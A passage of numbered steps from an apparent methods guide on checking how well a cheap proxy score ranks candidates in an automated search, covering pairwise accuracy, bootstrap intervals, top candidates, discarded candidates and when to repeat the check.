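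5. Within each group, count the pairs that the proxy puts in the right order, leaving out pairs that are tied on the larger task. Twelve candidates form 66 pairs. If 30 are ties and the proxy gets 27 of the other 36 right, its accuracy is 75%, where guessing gives 50%. A pair that is tied only on the proxy should stay in and count as half right, because there the proxy has missed a real difference.

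6. Report an interval. If the 36 pairs were independent, it would run from about 61% to 89%. The true interval is wider, because each candidate appears in several pairs. To allow for this, the team can draw 12 candidates at random from the group, with repeats, recalculate the accuracy and do this a thousand times. This is standard statistics. No study has established how high the accuracy must be for a search to succeed, so the team has to set its own threshold, preferably before it sees the results.

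7. Among the candidates with the highest fitness, compare the proxy's favourite with the one that does best on the larger task. The difference is the loss from trusting the proxy for the final choice. The experiments with Janus support checking the top candidates separately.

8. Count how many of the dropped candidates do better on the larger task than the typical late candidate. Even if none of the 12 does, the true share among all dropped candidates could still be as high as 22%. A larger sample would be better, but a small one can at least reveal a rule that regularly discards slow starters. Including this group is a judgement.

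9. Repeat the check when the search is allowed to change a new part of the system. The proxy in the document search by Nian and colleagues ranked index programs well but gave misleading scores once the search could change the training objective. Repeating it after a fixed number of generations is also sensible, but only the theory supports that, and how often to do it depends on how quickly the population changes.
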